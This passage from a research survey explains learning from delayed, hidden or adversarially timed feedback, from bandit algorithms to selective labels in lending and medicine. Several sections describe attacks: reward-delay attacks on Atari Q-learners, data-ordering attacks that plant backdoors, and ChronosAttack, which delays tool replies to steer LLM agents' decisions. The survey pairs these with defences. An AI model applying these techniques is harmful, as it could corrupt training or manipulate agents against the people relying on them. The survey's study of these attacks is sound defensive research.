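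These are the Manski bounds from the previous section, recalculated after every round. Lancewicki and colleagues use them in *optimistic-pessimistic successive elimination*, or OPSE. OPSE widens both estimates by √(2 ln T/m) to allow for chance, and drops an option only when its upper limit is below another option's lower limit. It is very unlikely to drop the best option, no matter how the delays depend on the rewards.

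In the example, A's upper estimate is 0.6 from the beginning because the learner has seen all of its failures, so OPSE never drops A. A's lower estimate starts at 0 and climbs as the successes arrive. If results match their expected frequencies, OPSE drops B at about round 38,700, compared with about round 18,400 without delay. The delay raises OPSE's regret from around 900 to around 1,900, far less than the 9,900 that standard elimination loses.

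For OPSE, delay adds about ln K times d(1 − gap/4) to the regret bound, once for the slowest inferior option and once for the best. The quantile is 1 − gap/4 because a pending share of gap/4 makes an option's interval gap/4 wide. For two such options, pending outcomes account for at most half of the difference between them, which leaves the other half for random error. The learner therefore has to wait for 97.5% of outcomes when the gap is 0.1 and 99.5% when it is 0.02, whereas half were enough when delays were unrelated to the outcome.

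Some of this loss is unavoidable. Lancewicki and colleagues prove that with two options, any learner's regret can reach half the gap times d(1 − 2 × gap).

The same completion works when a learner picks several options at once. *Merit-based Fair Combinatorial Semi-Bandit with Unrestricted Feedback Delays* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2024) applies it to a crowdsourcing platform that assigns tasks to several workers in each round. Tasks with a higher payoff can take longer to finish, so early averages may undervalue the most productive workers.

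Filling in the extremes throws away whatever the waiting time reveals, which is sometimes a great deal. If a network wants to send data by the fastest route, it is trying to minimize the delay itself, and a packet that has been travelling for 50 milliseconds already has a delay of at least that much. *Delay as Payoff in MAB* (Schlisselberg, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) shows that when a learner uses this information, delay adds roughly the mean delay of the fastest route to its regret. If longer is better, as with the time readers spend on a web page, delay adds roughly the second-longest mean delay. Consider three options with constant delays of 10, 500 and 1,000 rounds. A learner that wants the shortest delay gets a report pointing to the right option after 10 rounds, but one that wants the longest can't tell the two slowest options apart until round 500.

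### Learning without reports from the best option

OPSE can drop the second-best option only after the best option's lower limit rises above the second-best's upper limit, which requires reports from the best option. If none ever arrive, that lower limit never rises above zero. OPSE may still drop the worst options by comparing the others with each other, but it keeps trying the second-best as often as the best, so its regret is linear. Lancewicki and colleagues left open whether a learner could avoid this while keeping the regret added by delay dependent on only the slowest inferior option, rather than on the sum over all inferior options.

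Han gives a method that does, called Balanced Historical Optimism, or BHO. It works as follows:

- It fills every pending reward with 1, adds a margin for chance, and takes the result as the option's score.
- It remembers the lowest score that each option has ever had.
- Among the options whose remembered score is within a margin of the highest, it tries the one it has tried least. An option that falls out of this group can return later.

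The method uses no lower estimates. Filling in missing outcomes with 1 can only overstate an option, so apart from rare bad luck, the best option's score stays at or above its true average even if none of its outcomes arrive. The scores of the inferior options fall as their failures are reported, until they drop below the best option's score and the learner switches to it.

For any c from 0 up to but not including 1, let α be 1 − c, and let D be the longest time that any inferior option takes to report all but a share c × gap of its outcomes. Han proves that the regret grows no faster than

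Σ ln(eKT)/(α² × gap) + D ln²(eD)/α,

for D between 1 and T. At c = 1/4, D is the same 1 − gap/4 quantile that appears in the bound for OPSE, but only for the inferior options.

Hidden successes don't bias this learner, because it fills them in as 1, which is their correct value. The reporter in the first section, who hid half of treatment A's successes, would have no effect. A's filled-in average would be (300 + 300)/1,000 = 0.6, still above B's 0.5. But the learner also fills in hidden failures as 1, which inflates the average. If the reporter instead hid a sixth of B's results, all failures, B's filled-in average would be 0.67, and the learner would settle on B.

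Besides the squared logarithm, BHO's proven regret bound has very large constants, 18,473 on the exploration term and 9,264 on the delay term. With two options, a gap of 0.1 and no delay, the bound falls below the regret of always choosing the worse option only after about 35 million rounds, compared with about 1.7 million for OPSE. Both methods do much better in practice than their bounds guarantee, but BHO also explores more than it needs to. When rewards are fixed and arrive immediately, it tries inferior options four times as often as a simpler rule that always takes the highest remembered score. In Han's simulations without delay, its regret was 3.92 to 4.01 times that of the simpler rule. A variant that balances its choices only when the leading option has many pending outcomes keeps the guarantee and avoids the fourfold increase, at least for fixed rewards and bounded delays. Han did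 not include this variant in the experiments.

Those experiments covered 59 patterns of reporting, each over 262,144 rounds. BHO had lower average regret than OPSE in 56 and the same in three. In 11 of those 56, though, BHO's regret was at least 90% of the regret from trying all options equally. The simpler rule beat BHO in 40 of the 59. BHO's balancing helped mainly when there were many slow options. In a separate set of simulations with fixed delays, it had the lowest regret of all the methods when there were at least 16 options and the inferior ones reported 2,048 rounds late. Standard and phased successive elimination did worst of all in the 24 patterns where the best option reported only its failures. Each discarded the best option in all 768 runs.

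A test with real predictions shows the same trade-off. Han compared BHO with an ordinary upper-confidence-bound rule, which uses only the reported results, at choosing among four programs that recognise handwritten digits. When every prediction was confirmed immediately, or when delays did not distort the averages in the long run, the ordinary rule had 6% to 15% of the regret of choosing evenly among the programs over 16,384 rounds, and BHO had about 40%. Han then let the verifier report every error but confirm at most 5% of the best program's correct predictions. That program is right about 97% of the time, but at a 5% confirmation rate its visible accuracy settles at 66%, below that of all the others. Over 65,536 rounds, BHO had 19% of the regret of choosing evenly, and the ordinary rule had 31% to 32%. When the verifier did this to the two best programs, BHO still had 19%, while the ordinary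 rule did worse than choosing evenly.

### Two worlds with the same data

BHO's guarantee fails at c = 1, when the share of inferior options' outcomes that stays hidden is as large as the gap. No other method would fix this. Suppose a learner chooses between two options, and for each it sees a success 40% of the time and a failure 50% of the time. The other 10% of outcomes stay hidden for good. In World 1, option 1's hidden outcomes are all successes and option 2's are all failures. In World 2 it is the other way round. The learner sees the same data in both worlds, so it can't tell which option is better.

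| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Successes shown | 40% | 40% |
| Failures shown | 50% | 50% |
| Outcomes hidden | 10% | 10% |
| True success rate in World 1 | 50% | 40% |
| True success rate in World 2 | 40% | 50% |

Whatever the learner does, it has the same probability of seeing any particular sequence of reports in both worlds, so on average it makes the same choices in both. Let N₁ and N₂ be the average number of times it picks each option over T rounds, so that N₁ + N₂ = T. Each wrong choice loses 0.1 successes on average, so the learner's regret is 0.1N₂ in World 1 and 0.1N₁ in World 2. These add up to 0.1T, so at least one of them must be 0.05T or more. Over 100,000 rounds, the learner loses at least 5,000 successes on average in one of the worlds. Neither randomising nor more data helps. Han proves more generally that with K options, the learner's regret is at least (1 −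 1/K) × gap × T in some world.

If the hidden outcomes arrive after d rounds instead of never, the worlds look the same only until then. In one of them, the learner still loses 0.05 per round during the wait, but afterwards it can start to tell the worlds apart. A bounded delay therefore adds a fixed amount to the regret, while outcomes that stay hidden can make it grow forever.

When inferior options hide slightly less than the gap, a learner can still solve the problem, but slowly. If they hide half as much as the gap, c is 1/2, and the exploration term in BHO's bound is four times as large as with nothing hidden. At nine-tenths of the gap, it is a hundred times as large. Han shows that in some families of problems every learner's regret grows with 1/α², so this steep rise isn't a weakness of the method. Regret grows this fast because the hidden outcomes can cancel most of the visible difference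 between the options, and the number of samples needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse of its square.

### When one option's results inform another's

In the problems so far, a report on one option gave no information about the others. In a *linear bandit*, each option has n numerical features, and its average loss is a weighted sum of them, with the same unknown weights for every option. (A loss is a reward with the sign reversed.) A shop can then learn about one advertisement from the results of similar ones.

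*Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour, 2026) proves that delay unrelated to the loss is no worse in a linear bandit than in an ordinary one. It increases regret by about the largest mean delay of any option, regardless of the number of features, n. The best earlier bound multiplied the mean delay by n^(3/2), which is 1,000 when there are 100 features.

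When delay depends on the loss, the extra loss it causes rises to about √n times the largest mean delay, and Schlisselberg and colleagues show that, up to logarithmic factors, no learner can avoid this. Delay is hard to handle here because one missing result affects the estimates for many options at once. A high value might raise the estimated loss of one option and lower that of another, so no single way of filling the gap is optimistic for both. Their algorithm therefore makes separate upper and lower estimates for each option, filling every gap with whichever extreme value raises the upper estimate or lowers the lower one.

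Many small uncertainties then add up, so to rank the options to within ε, the algorithm has to wait until all but a share ε/√n of its sample has arrived. At most a fraction 1/k of delays can be longer than k times the mean, so the wait lasts at most √n/ε mean delays. The remaining options lose about ε per round, so waiting adds at most about √n times the mean delay to the total loss. In an ordinary bandit, the algorithm can tolerate a missing share of about ε, and the same calculation gives a loss of about one mean delay.

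Features also remove most of the benefit when the delay is itself what the learner is trying to minimize, as in the routing example. A long silence in an ordinary bandit counts against the option the learner tried, but in a linear bandit the learner may be studying one option by trying others, and their silence is little evidence about it. Schlisselberg and colleagues construct problems in which the best option reports immediately and the learner still incurs a loss proportional to the maximum delay.

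### Delays chosen by an adversary

All these results assume that delays follow fixed probabilities. An adversary could instead choose each report's delay to do as much damage as possible. In most research on this problem, the adversary sets the delays without regard to the outcomes.

The damage then depends on whether the options stay the same. If each has a fixed average loss, the added regret depends on the largest number of reports outstanding at any time. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues show in *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* that it is about this number times the average gap between an option's loss and the best option's. If the adversary also chooses the losses, round by round, the best achievable regret is about √(KT) + √D, where K is the number of options, T is the number of rounds and D is the sum of all the delays. With ten options,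 a million rounds and every report 100 rounds late, the delay adds no more than about 100 to the regret when the averages are fixed, leaving constants aside. When an adversary chooses the losses, √D is 10,000, about three times the 3,200 from √(KT). Delay can add more regret in this case because a late report may describe conditions that no longer exist, whereas a report on a fixed average is just as useful when it arrives late.

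The square root arises because the total delay an adversary needs grows roughly with the square of the number of extra tries it forces. *Lipschitz Bandits with Arbitrary Feedback Delays* (2026) considers a continuous range of options in which similar options have similar rewards. Its learner tries each candidate until it has a set number of reports. To force *a* extra tries of one candidate, the adversary has to hold back *a* reports until the last of those tries. Even if the tries are in consecutive rounds, the earliest report is then at least *a* rounds late, the next at least *a* − 1, and so on, for a total of at least *a*(*a* + 1)/2. A budget of 5,050 rounds of delay is therefore enough to force 100 extra tries, and doubling that number takes about four times the budget.

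*Regret Bounds for Adversarial Contextual Bandits with General Function Approximation and Delayed Feedback* (Levy, 2025) finds the same √D when the learner also sees a description of each case and chooses among a finite set of decision rules. With M rules, both terms grow by a factor of √(ln M). For a learner that has to predict losses from the description, the proven upper limit on the extra loss from delay exceeds the known lower limit by a factor of the square root of the longest delay, so the true extra loss is still uncertain.

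A learner usually doesn't know in advance whether it faces fixed averages or an adversary. The algorithm in *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret*, by Schlisselberg and colleagues, handles both cases by starting like successive elimination but still trying rejected options occasionally. If a rejected option performs about as badly as before, the algorithm halves the chance of trying it again. If the option performs clearly better, the algorithm doubles that chance, and after enough such results it switches to a method designed for adversarial losses. These checks are necessary because an adversary could make an option good as soon as the learner rejects it. Occasional retries would also have let the learner return to treatment A, whose late successes arrived only after the learner had dropped it, although the paper's guarantee does not cover delays that depend on the outcome.

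A more dangerous adversary would see each outcome before choosing how long to delay it. *Delay as Payoff in MAB* points out that an adversary can already link delays to losses when both are adversarial and the delays can differ between options. For options with fixed average losses, Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour say that adversarial delays that depend on the loss are unexplored, even in ordinary bandits. The two worlds above show that an adversary that can hold back a tenth of each option's outcomes for d rounds can make the learner lose at least 0.05 × d.

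## What can an adversary do by controlling timing alone?

In the previous section, each late report was labelled with the choice it belonged to. Many learning programs receive no such label and credit each reward to the action they have just taken, so an adversary who delays a reward also moves the credit for it to another action. Even if every outcome is correctly labelled and eventually arrives, an adversary who sets the order of the training examples can change what a neural network learns.

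### Credit for the wrong action

Suppose option A always earns a reward of 1 and option B always earns 0. The learner tries B, then A, then B again, and the adversary delivers each reward one step late.

| Step | Action | Reward earned | Reward delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 0 | none |
| 2 | A | 1 | 0, from step 1 |
| 3 | B | 0 | 1, from step 2 |

The learner records 0 for A and 1 for B, the reverse of the truth, although both rewards are genuine and arrive in the right order. If it keeps alternating, it will make the same mistake at every step. In the previous section, the bias faded as A's delayed successes arrived. Here the late arrivals cause the error, so more of them won't correct it.

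Sarkar, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Delay Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested such attacks on *deep Q-learning*. In this method, a neural network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each action, the learner stores the situation, the action, the reward r and the next situation s′. It then moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards

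r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) over all next actions a′),

where γ is a number just below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The method can handle rewards that really do come late. If a good shot in Pong wins the point a second later, the learner first raises its estimate for the moment before the point, and repeated updates then pass the value back to the shot. But this works only if each reward is stored with the step at which it occurred.

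### Delayed rewards in Pong and Breakout

Sarkar and colleagues consider an adversary that has taken over the scheduler, the software that decides when each task on a computer runs. The adversary can read the learner's memory but can't change any reward. At each step, it adds the newest reward to a store of recent genuine rewards and chooses which to deliver. It can hold a reward for at most eight steps before discarding it.

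In the untargeted attack, the adversary wants the learner to play badly. Sarkar and colleagues trained a second Q-network to choose rewards from the store. The true effect of a choice shows only at the end of training, so they rewarded this network for pushing the learner towards actions the learner currently rated poorly. The learner ended up scoring near −21 in Pong, the lowest possible score, and near zero in Breakout.

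Delivering a random reward from the store did about as much damage as the elaborate attack, and so did delaying every reward by exactly eight steps. The fixed delay, unlike the other two attacks, discards no rewards, so its result shows that changing the timing alone was enough to prevent learning. Doubling the limit to 16 steps made little difference. The attacks also ruined networks that had already learned to play.

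Steering the learner towards a particular behaviour took more skill. In the targeted attack, the adversary wanted the learner to stay still in situations where a good player would move. A simple rule worked well. The adversary delivered the highest stored reward if the learner currently preferred to stay still, and the lowest if it didn't. Both this rule and a trained attacker clearly beat random delivery, which did no better than chance. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, reports success in 75% of the targeted situations, a figure presumably read from the original graphs.

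Sarkar and colleagues then added secure timestamps as a basic defence, which exposed any reward delivered out of order. The adversary could still skip rewards or delay the whole sequence, and the learner's score stayed near −20 in Pong and far below normal in Breakout. The defence fails because rewards can arrive in order and still each be attached to the wrong action, as in the three-step example.

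### Binding each reward to its step

A stronger defence compares each timestamp with the learner's own record of its actions. The learner numbers every step, and the reward source signs each reward together with its step number. The learner stores each action and updates its estimate for that action only when the matching reward arrives. In the example, it would correctly record 0 for B after step 2 and 1 for A after step 3, with one reward still outstanding.

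This stops misplaced credit completely, but the adversary can still drop or postpone reports. It could deliver A's failures and withhold A's successes, as in the first section. The gaps in the numbering show the learner which rewards are missing, so it can fill them in with the highest and lowest possible values, as the methods in the previous section do. If the learner instead waits for every reward before continuing, the adversary can halt training by withholding just one.

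Misplaced credit also arises without an adversary. *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sintes, Bušić and Zhu, 2026) compares agents that receive their observations late with agents whose actions take effect late. Sintes and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the best possible behaviour is the same in both cases. Yet standard algorithms have more trouble learning with late actions, partly because they credit rewards to the wrong actions. In a simulated task that requires several walkers to coordinate, the researchers avoided this problem by training agents with late observations and then using them, without retraining, where actions were late.

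The Atari results show how badly an unprotected Q-learner can fail, on two games and with one family of algorithms. Whether a current system is vulnerable depends mainly on whether its software matches rewards to actions by label or by time of arrival, so these results alone don't establish that one is.

### Why the order of examples matters

In supervised learning, each label normally comes attached to its example, so the learner cannot match it to the wrong one. The order of the examples can still affect what a neural network learns, because *gradient descent* changes the network's weights a little after each small batch, and every change affects the next one. Order would make no difference if the learner only computed an average.

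Let θ stand for the weights and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of each change. Let g_A be the gradient for batch A, the direction in which its error rises fastest, and let H_A describe how that gradient changes as the weights move. Define g_B and H_B in the same way for batch B, all at the starting weights. Up to smaller terms, training on the two batches gives

A then B: θ − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_B g_A

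B then A: θ − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_A g_B.

Only the last term depends on the order. Suppose the network has a single weight w, which starts at 0. Batch A has the error ½(w − 1)² and pulls w towards 1, while B has the error ½(w + 1)² and pulls it towards −1. With a learning rate of 0.5, training on A and then B leaves w at −0.25, and the opposite order leaves it at +0.25. With a rate of 0.01, the results are −0.0001 and +0.0001.

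Such small effects mostly cancel when the order is random. LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, points out that the sum of random effects grows with the square root of the number of steps, while the sum of effects that all point the same way grows in proportion to the number of steps. Over 10,000 steps, random effects add up to 100 times the effect of one step, and effects that point the same way add up to 10,000 times.

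Early batches can have a lasting influence because a network's error usually has many low regions, unlike the error in the one-weight example. The first updates help determine which region training enters, and later updates may only refine the solution there. Order also tends to matter less later because learning rates usually fall during training, and the order term shrinks with their square. But LeDoux expects each feature a network learns to have its own sensitive period, so checking the order only at the start of training would not be enough.

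### Attacks that only reorder the data

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, turned this effect into an attack. Their adversary sits between the stored data and the learner and cannot access the learner's network. During the first *epoch*, or full pass through the data, it only observes the data and trains its own small network on the same examples. Afterward, it ranks the examples by its network's prediction error and delivers them in a harmful order, such as easiest to hardest. It either reorders whole batches, leaving each a random mixture, or sorts individual examples into new batches.

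The table shows accuracy on test data for two sets of small photographs and one of news articles. Each range covers four harmful orders.

| Dataset | Normal training | Whole batches rearranged | Individual examples sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 kinds of image | 90.5% | 78.2% to 79.7% | 26.1% to 31.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 kinds of image | 75.6% | 51.5% to 54.0% | 18.0% to 31.4% |
| AG News, news topics | 90.9% | 90.4% to 91.8% | 56.5% to 89.2% |

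These figures come from each network's best epoch. With sorted examples, the best epoch was the first, before the attack had started. The image classifiers then fell to nearly random guessing. Sorting does more damage because it makes successive batches differ much more than random batches do.

Rearranging whole batches was far less effective when the learner drew new random batches in every epoch, lowering accuracy by at most about three percentage points on any of the datasets. But one epoch of rearranged batches early in training left CIFAR-10 accuracy three points lower even 90 epochs later.

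Shumailov and colleagues also planted *backdoors*, which make a network give the adversary's chosen answer whenever an image contains a certain pattern. The adversary works out how a batch of doctored images would change the weights, then searches for genuine images that would change them in nearly the same way. On CIFAR-10, with 32 images per batch, one pattern covering the whole image produced the chosen answer 91% of the time if the adversary could inspect the network, and 56% if it could not. Using doctored images produced it over 99% of the time. A second pattern, made of white lines, produced it only 34% and 18% of the time, compared with about 11% without an attack. This method repeats some images and leaves out others, so it combines reordering with omission.

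### How much order matters in newer experiments

In a recent experiment, LeDoux trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 9,973. The training data contained only 0.3% of all possible pairs. When LeDoux shuffled the data anew for each epoch, or pass through the data, the network answered 0.30% of test questions correctly after 5,000 epochs. When LeDoux kept the same order throughout, accuracy reached 99.5% after 487 epochs with a designed order and 659 with a random one. Sorting the pairs by their answers prevented learning.

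The effect was much smaller when data was plentiful. With a divisor of 97 and about a quarter of all pairs to train on, the network learned the task either way, and a fixed order saved only about 9% of the epochs. LeDoux also notes that remainders repeat in cycles, so almost any fixed order contains patterns that help with this task. That may not be true of other subjects.

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Neurons Die*, found a much weaker effect on handwritten digits. They chose 100 of the 60,000 training images to go first, aiming to make some of the network's units stop responding. Accuracy after five epochs fell from 95.93% to 95.04%, in a single run of each condition. Falsifying the data did far more harm than reordering it in this case. Adding 200 artificial images usually lowered accuracy to between 86% and 88%, even though the learner shuffled the data.

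Evidence from language models is less alarming, but none of it involves an order chosen by an adversary. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared random order with three orders based on linguistic difficulty in Pythia, a family of open language models. The models went through the same phases of learning under every order, and differences in training stability narrowed as the models grew. However, *Fresh in memory* (2025) reports that models with up to 8 billion parameters carry internal signals of when they learned a fact during fine-tuning, and that these signals survive long training on shuffled data. Such signals are very different from a backdoor, and the image-classifier results alone can't establish that reordering would plant one in a large language model.

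### Taking the order out of the adversary's hands

The simplest protection is to have an independent process shuffle the data just before training. LeDoux recommends this especially when one model prepares training data for another and is rewarded for the second model's performance, since the first model might find influential data orders without anyone intending it to. But a shuffle protects the learner only if nobody can interfere afterwards, and the adversary that Shumailov and colleagues describe can operate in the disk or the operating system. Shumailov and colleagues therefore want developers to be able to prove where the randomness came from.

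*zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes random numbers that anyone can verify. With 50,000 examples and batches of 100, a dishonest trainer could then choose only among the epoch's 500 prescribed batches, instead of assembling any 100 examples it liked. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) supplies a record that a verifier could use to check the order. The system signs a fingerprint of each batch and of the weights before and after it, links these entries in a chain, and replays a random sample of updates. It slowed training by at most 19% on language models with up to 2 billion parameters. The record shows the order of the batches, but a verifier would still need public random numbers to know that the trainer hadn't picked a convenient one.

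Defences against altered data do not necessarily protect against reordering. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) assumes that the data order stays fixed, so its guarantees don't cover an adversary who changes it. In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) repeat parts of a training run on several companies' servers and compare the results. They identified 99.6% of malicious servers in a test where half the servers planted backdoors. They mention that reordering alone can plant a backdoor, but the attacks they tested used doctored data.

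### Late evidence in a language model's context

Timing can also influence a language model after training, when it uses information in its context to make a decision. *Order Matters* (2025) cites evidence that the order of the examples in a prompt can affect accuracy about as much as the choice of examples. *ChronosAttack* (Vashagh, 2026) applied this idea to *agents*, models that call external tools and act on the results. The adversary could delay a tool's reply but not change it, and wanted the agent to choose option A from three options.

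In one task, the agent chose a backup provider after receiving reports on reliability, risk and cost. Delaying the reliability report by 136 milliseconds put it last. In the other task, a 66-millisecond delay swapped the first two reports on shipping companies. Vashagh found these orders using GPT-5.6 Sol and applied them unchanged to the other models. Each entry below is based on 30 runs.

| Model | Chose A as backup provider: normal → delayed | Chose A as shipping company: normal → delayed |
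|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% → 83% | 10% → 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47% → 93% | 0% → 0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% → 7% | 100% → 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7% → 13% | 13% → 20% |

The same delay made GPT and Claude favour one option and pushed Gemini away from it, so an adversary would need to test each model first. DeepSeek's small changes may be chance, because in a separate set of 15 runs it chose A as the shipping company 33% of the time with no delay. The experiment is more relevant to current systems than Pong is because it uses recent models, but it covers only two artificial decisions and doesn't change the models' learned weights.

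An agent can protect itself by waiting for all the replies and reading them in a fixed order. With this defence, GPT and Claude never chose A in either task. The models remained sensitive to order, but the adversary no longer controlled it. Vashagh also tried running every possible order and accepting an answer only if at least four of the six runs agreed. Claude's runs split three to three on the backup provider in all ten trials, so the agent made no choice. The number of runs grows quickly with this check, and six replies would need 720. Waiting needs only one run, but an adversary can stall an agent that waits for every tool.

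## What happens when the learner's own choices decide which outcomes are seen?

In most of the cases so far, a separate reporter decided which outcomes reached the learner, but often the learner's own decisions determine this. A bank finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, and a court finds out whether a defendant reoffends only if it releases them. The learner's current beliefs therefore determine which outcomes it can see next, so some mistakes are never corrected.

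### Selective labels

Machine-learning researchers call this the *selective labels problem*. Let X be what a lender knows about an applicant, Y whether the applicant repays, and D the lender's decision, with D = 1 if it grants the loan. The lender wants to know P(Y | X), the chance that an applicant like this one repays. But its records show only P(Y | X, D = 1), the chance for applicants it has judged to be good risks (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*).

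The default rate among accepted applicants can be much lower than the rate among all applicants. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) uses data from a lender that accepted 39,579 applicants, rejected 18,047 and granted some loans without screening. The default rate in the unscreened group was 1.7 times the rate among accepted applicants. Treating the accepted applicants as typical would therefore underestimate the default rate by about 40%.

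Knowing X does not always solve the problem. A judge may react to something in the courtroom that the records leave out, and the outcomes are then missing not at random. Even with complete records, some people may have no chance of release. De-Arteaga and colleagues give the example of New Hampshire, where a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail. This violates *positivity*, the condition that every kind of case has some chance of having its outcome revealed. A model can then only extrapolate to these defendants from others.

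Testing the model on past cases may not expose the error, because the test cases went through the same selection. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes this as the core difficulty in judging whether an AI system would improve on human decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues demonstrated the problem with records of 47,305 children referred to a child-welfare hotline, whose staff decide which calls to investigate. In a version of the data with partly artificial labels, a model trained only on investigated cases gave inflated risk scores to children whom staff had confidently and correctly screened out. Its results on the investigated cases did not reveal this. With the real labels, the model mostly agreed with the staff about such children, so the problem does not always arise.

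### Mistakes that last and mistakes that don't

Suppose a loan earns $100 if the borrower repays and loses $400 otherwise, so lending is profitable when more than 80% of borrowers repay. The true repayment rate is 90% in group A and 70% in group B. The lender makes ten loans to each group and, by chance, seven are repaid in group A and nine in group B. It then lends only to groups whose observed repayment rate so far is at least 80%.

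The lender is too optimistic about group B, so it keeps lending and receiving evidence. After ten more loans, it can expect 16 of its 20 loans there to have been repaid, which is the break-even rate. On average, it stops after fewer than 20 further loans and loses less than $1,000 on them. The lender is too pessimistic about group A, so it makes no more loans there and its estimate stays at 70% permanently. Lending to the applicants it rejects would have earned it $50 each on average, or $500,000 over the next 10,000.

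Such bad luck is fairly common. Group A has a 7% chance of producing seven or fewer repayments out of ten. If the lender recalculates its average after every loan from the tenth onwards, the chance that it will ever abandon group A rises to about 21%, and it is certain to abandon group B eventually.

*Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* (2021) calls wrongful rejections "self-fulfilling" and wrongful acceptances "self-correcting". It proposes adding invented favourable labels to the training data, which makes the model more likely to accept doubtful applicants. If a favourable label was wrong, the resulting loan reveals the mistake. *Unbiased Decisions Reduce Regret* (2023) reports that without a remedy of this kind, bias builds up in the training data as the lender keeps updating its model on its own decisions. A lender can also stop selecting applicants for a while. The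 platform in *Inclusive FinTech Lending via Contrastive Learning and Domain Adaptation* (2023), which had approved about 37% of first applications, approved every application for three weeks so that researchers could see how all the borrowers behaved.

Some medical datasets count untested patients as healthy, so the missing outcomes are not visible. Chang and Wiens (2024) study this problem in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*. Suppose 20% of people in each of two groups have a disease, and doctors test 80% of one group and 40% of the other, chosen at random. The records will show the disease in 16% of the first group and 8% of the second. If a hospital then allocates the same number of tests in proportion to recorded cases, it will again test 80% and 40%, and the false difference will persist. Chang and Wiens cite evidence that doctors test women too rarely for cardiovascular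 disease, and warn that a model trained on such records could recommend fewer tests for women.

### Apple tasting

Computer scientists call a simple form of this problem *apple tasting*. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) traces it to work by Helmbold and others in 1992 and 2000. A worker in a packing plant looks at apples one at a time and guesses which are rotten, but finds out whether a guess was right only by tasting the apple. A spam filter has a similar problem if users correct only the mistakes they see in their inbox.

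The learner has to taste some apples that it expects to be uninformative or unpleasant. Suppose it would make at most M mistakes with full feedback before finding a perfect rule, but it now tastes only the apples its rule calls good, plus a random fraction p of the rest. It discovers each wrongly rejected apple with probability p, so it makes about 1/p such mistakes for each one it discovers, or at most M/p in total. The random tasting adds at most pT bad apples over T rounds. The sum M/p + pT is smallest when p = √(M/T), which gives 2√(MT). For M = 10 and 100,000 apples, the learner tastes 1% of the apples it would otherwise reject and makes at most about 2,000 mistakes on average. The number of mistakes per apple falls towards zero as T grows, which is how *Apple Tasting* (2023) defines successful learning in this setting.

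Until recently, nearly all known methods relied on such random checks. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) proves that they are unnecessary in principle. If a set of rules is learnable with full feedback in the easiest standard setting, a learner that never randomises can also learn it from apple-tasting feedback. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) extends the problem to learners that also choose the order in which they judge cases.

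### Abandoning an option after bad luck

In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) propose the *hot stove effect* as an alternative to the usual explanation that people and organisations often avoid risk because they dislike it. The name comes from Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and never again sits on any stove lid, hot or cold.

Suppose one option always pays 1 and another pays either 0 or 2 with equal probability. A learner starts with the risky option and switches to the safe one as soon as the risky option's average falls below 1. Half of all such learners switch after the first try. The rest continue, but their average will also fall below 1 in a long enough series of even bets, and then they switch too. Every learner ends up with the safe option, even though both options pay the same on average and none of the learners dislikes risk.

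Denrell (2024) proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that this bias appears even if the learner only tries an option less often after bad results, without abandoning it completely. Suppose an option pays +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a learner tries it once, then nine more times if the first result was good but only once more if it was bad. The learner's final average has an expected value of 0.1 after a good first result, which the later results dilute, and −0.5 after a bad one. Since the two cases are equally likely, the overall expected value is −0.2, although the option's true value is 0. Denrell also shows that most learners who update by Bayes' rule will underestimate an option under such conditions, so reasoning correctly from the visible results does not remove the bias.

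Experiments with people partly support this account. In *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, an option became better or worse during the task. Some participants saw only the results of their own choices, while others also saw what the unchosen option would have paid. The table shows how often participants chose the better option in the second period.

| | An option became worse | An option became better |
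|---|---|---|
| Saw only their own results | 67% | 44% |
| Saw both options' results | 64% | 52% |

People were slower to exploit improvements, as the hot stove effect predicts. Seeing both results reduced the difference only from 23 percentage points to 12, so about half of it must have another cause.

Watching others might help, since their choices can draw a person back to an option they have given up. In the experiments in *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, however, social information affected fewer than 20% of decisions, and most participants still avoided risk, though by a smaller majority. The review *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* adds that people who learn from experience more often behave as if they underweight rare events. The hot stove effect is an exception to this pattern, and it depends partly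 on whether people learn what the rejected option would have yielded.

### When trying an option does not reveal its reward

The lender could avoid its mistake about group A by using an optimistic rule, such as an upper confidence bound. Group A's margin would stay wide while the group received no loans, so the lender would eventually lend to it again. This works because granting a loan reveals the outcome. Optimism can fail if the learner must take a separate action to see its reward.

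Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, illustrate this with a corridor that has a small coin at the near end and a large coin at the far end. The learner receives the value of any coin it collects but can see that value only if it has first pushed a button, which reduces its reward. An optimistic learner assumes that both coins are equally valuable, so it has no reason to push the button and walks to the nearer coin. It then repeats this choice forever because collecting the coin teaches it nothing.

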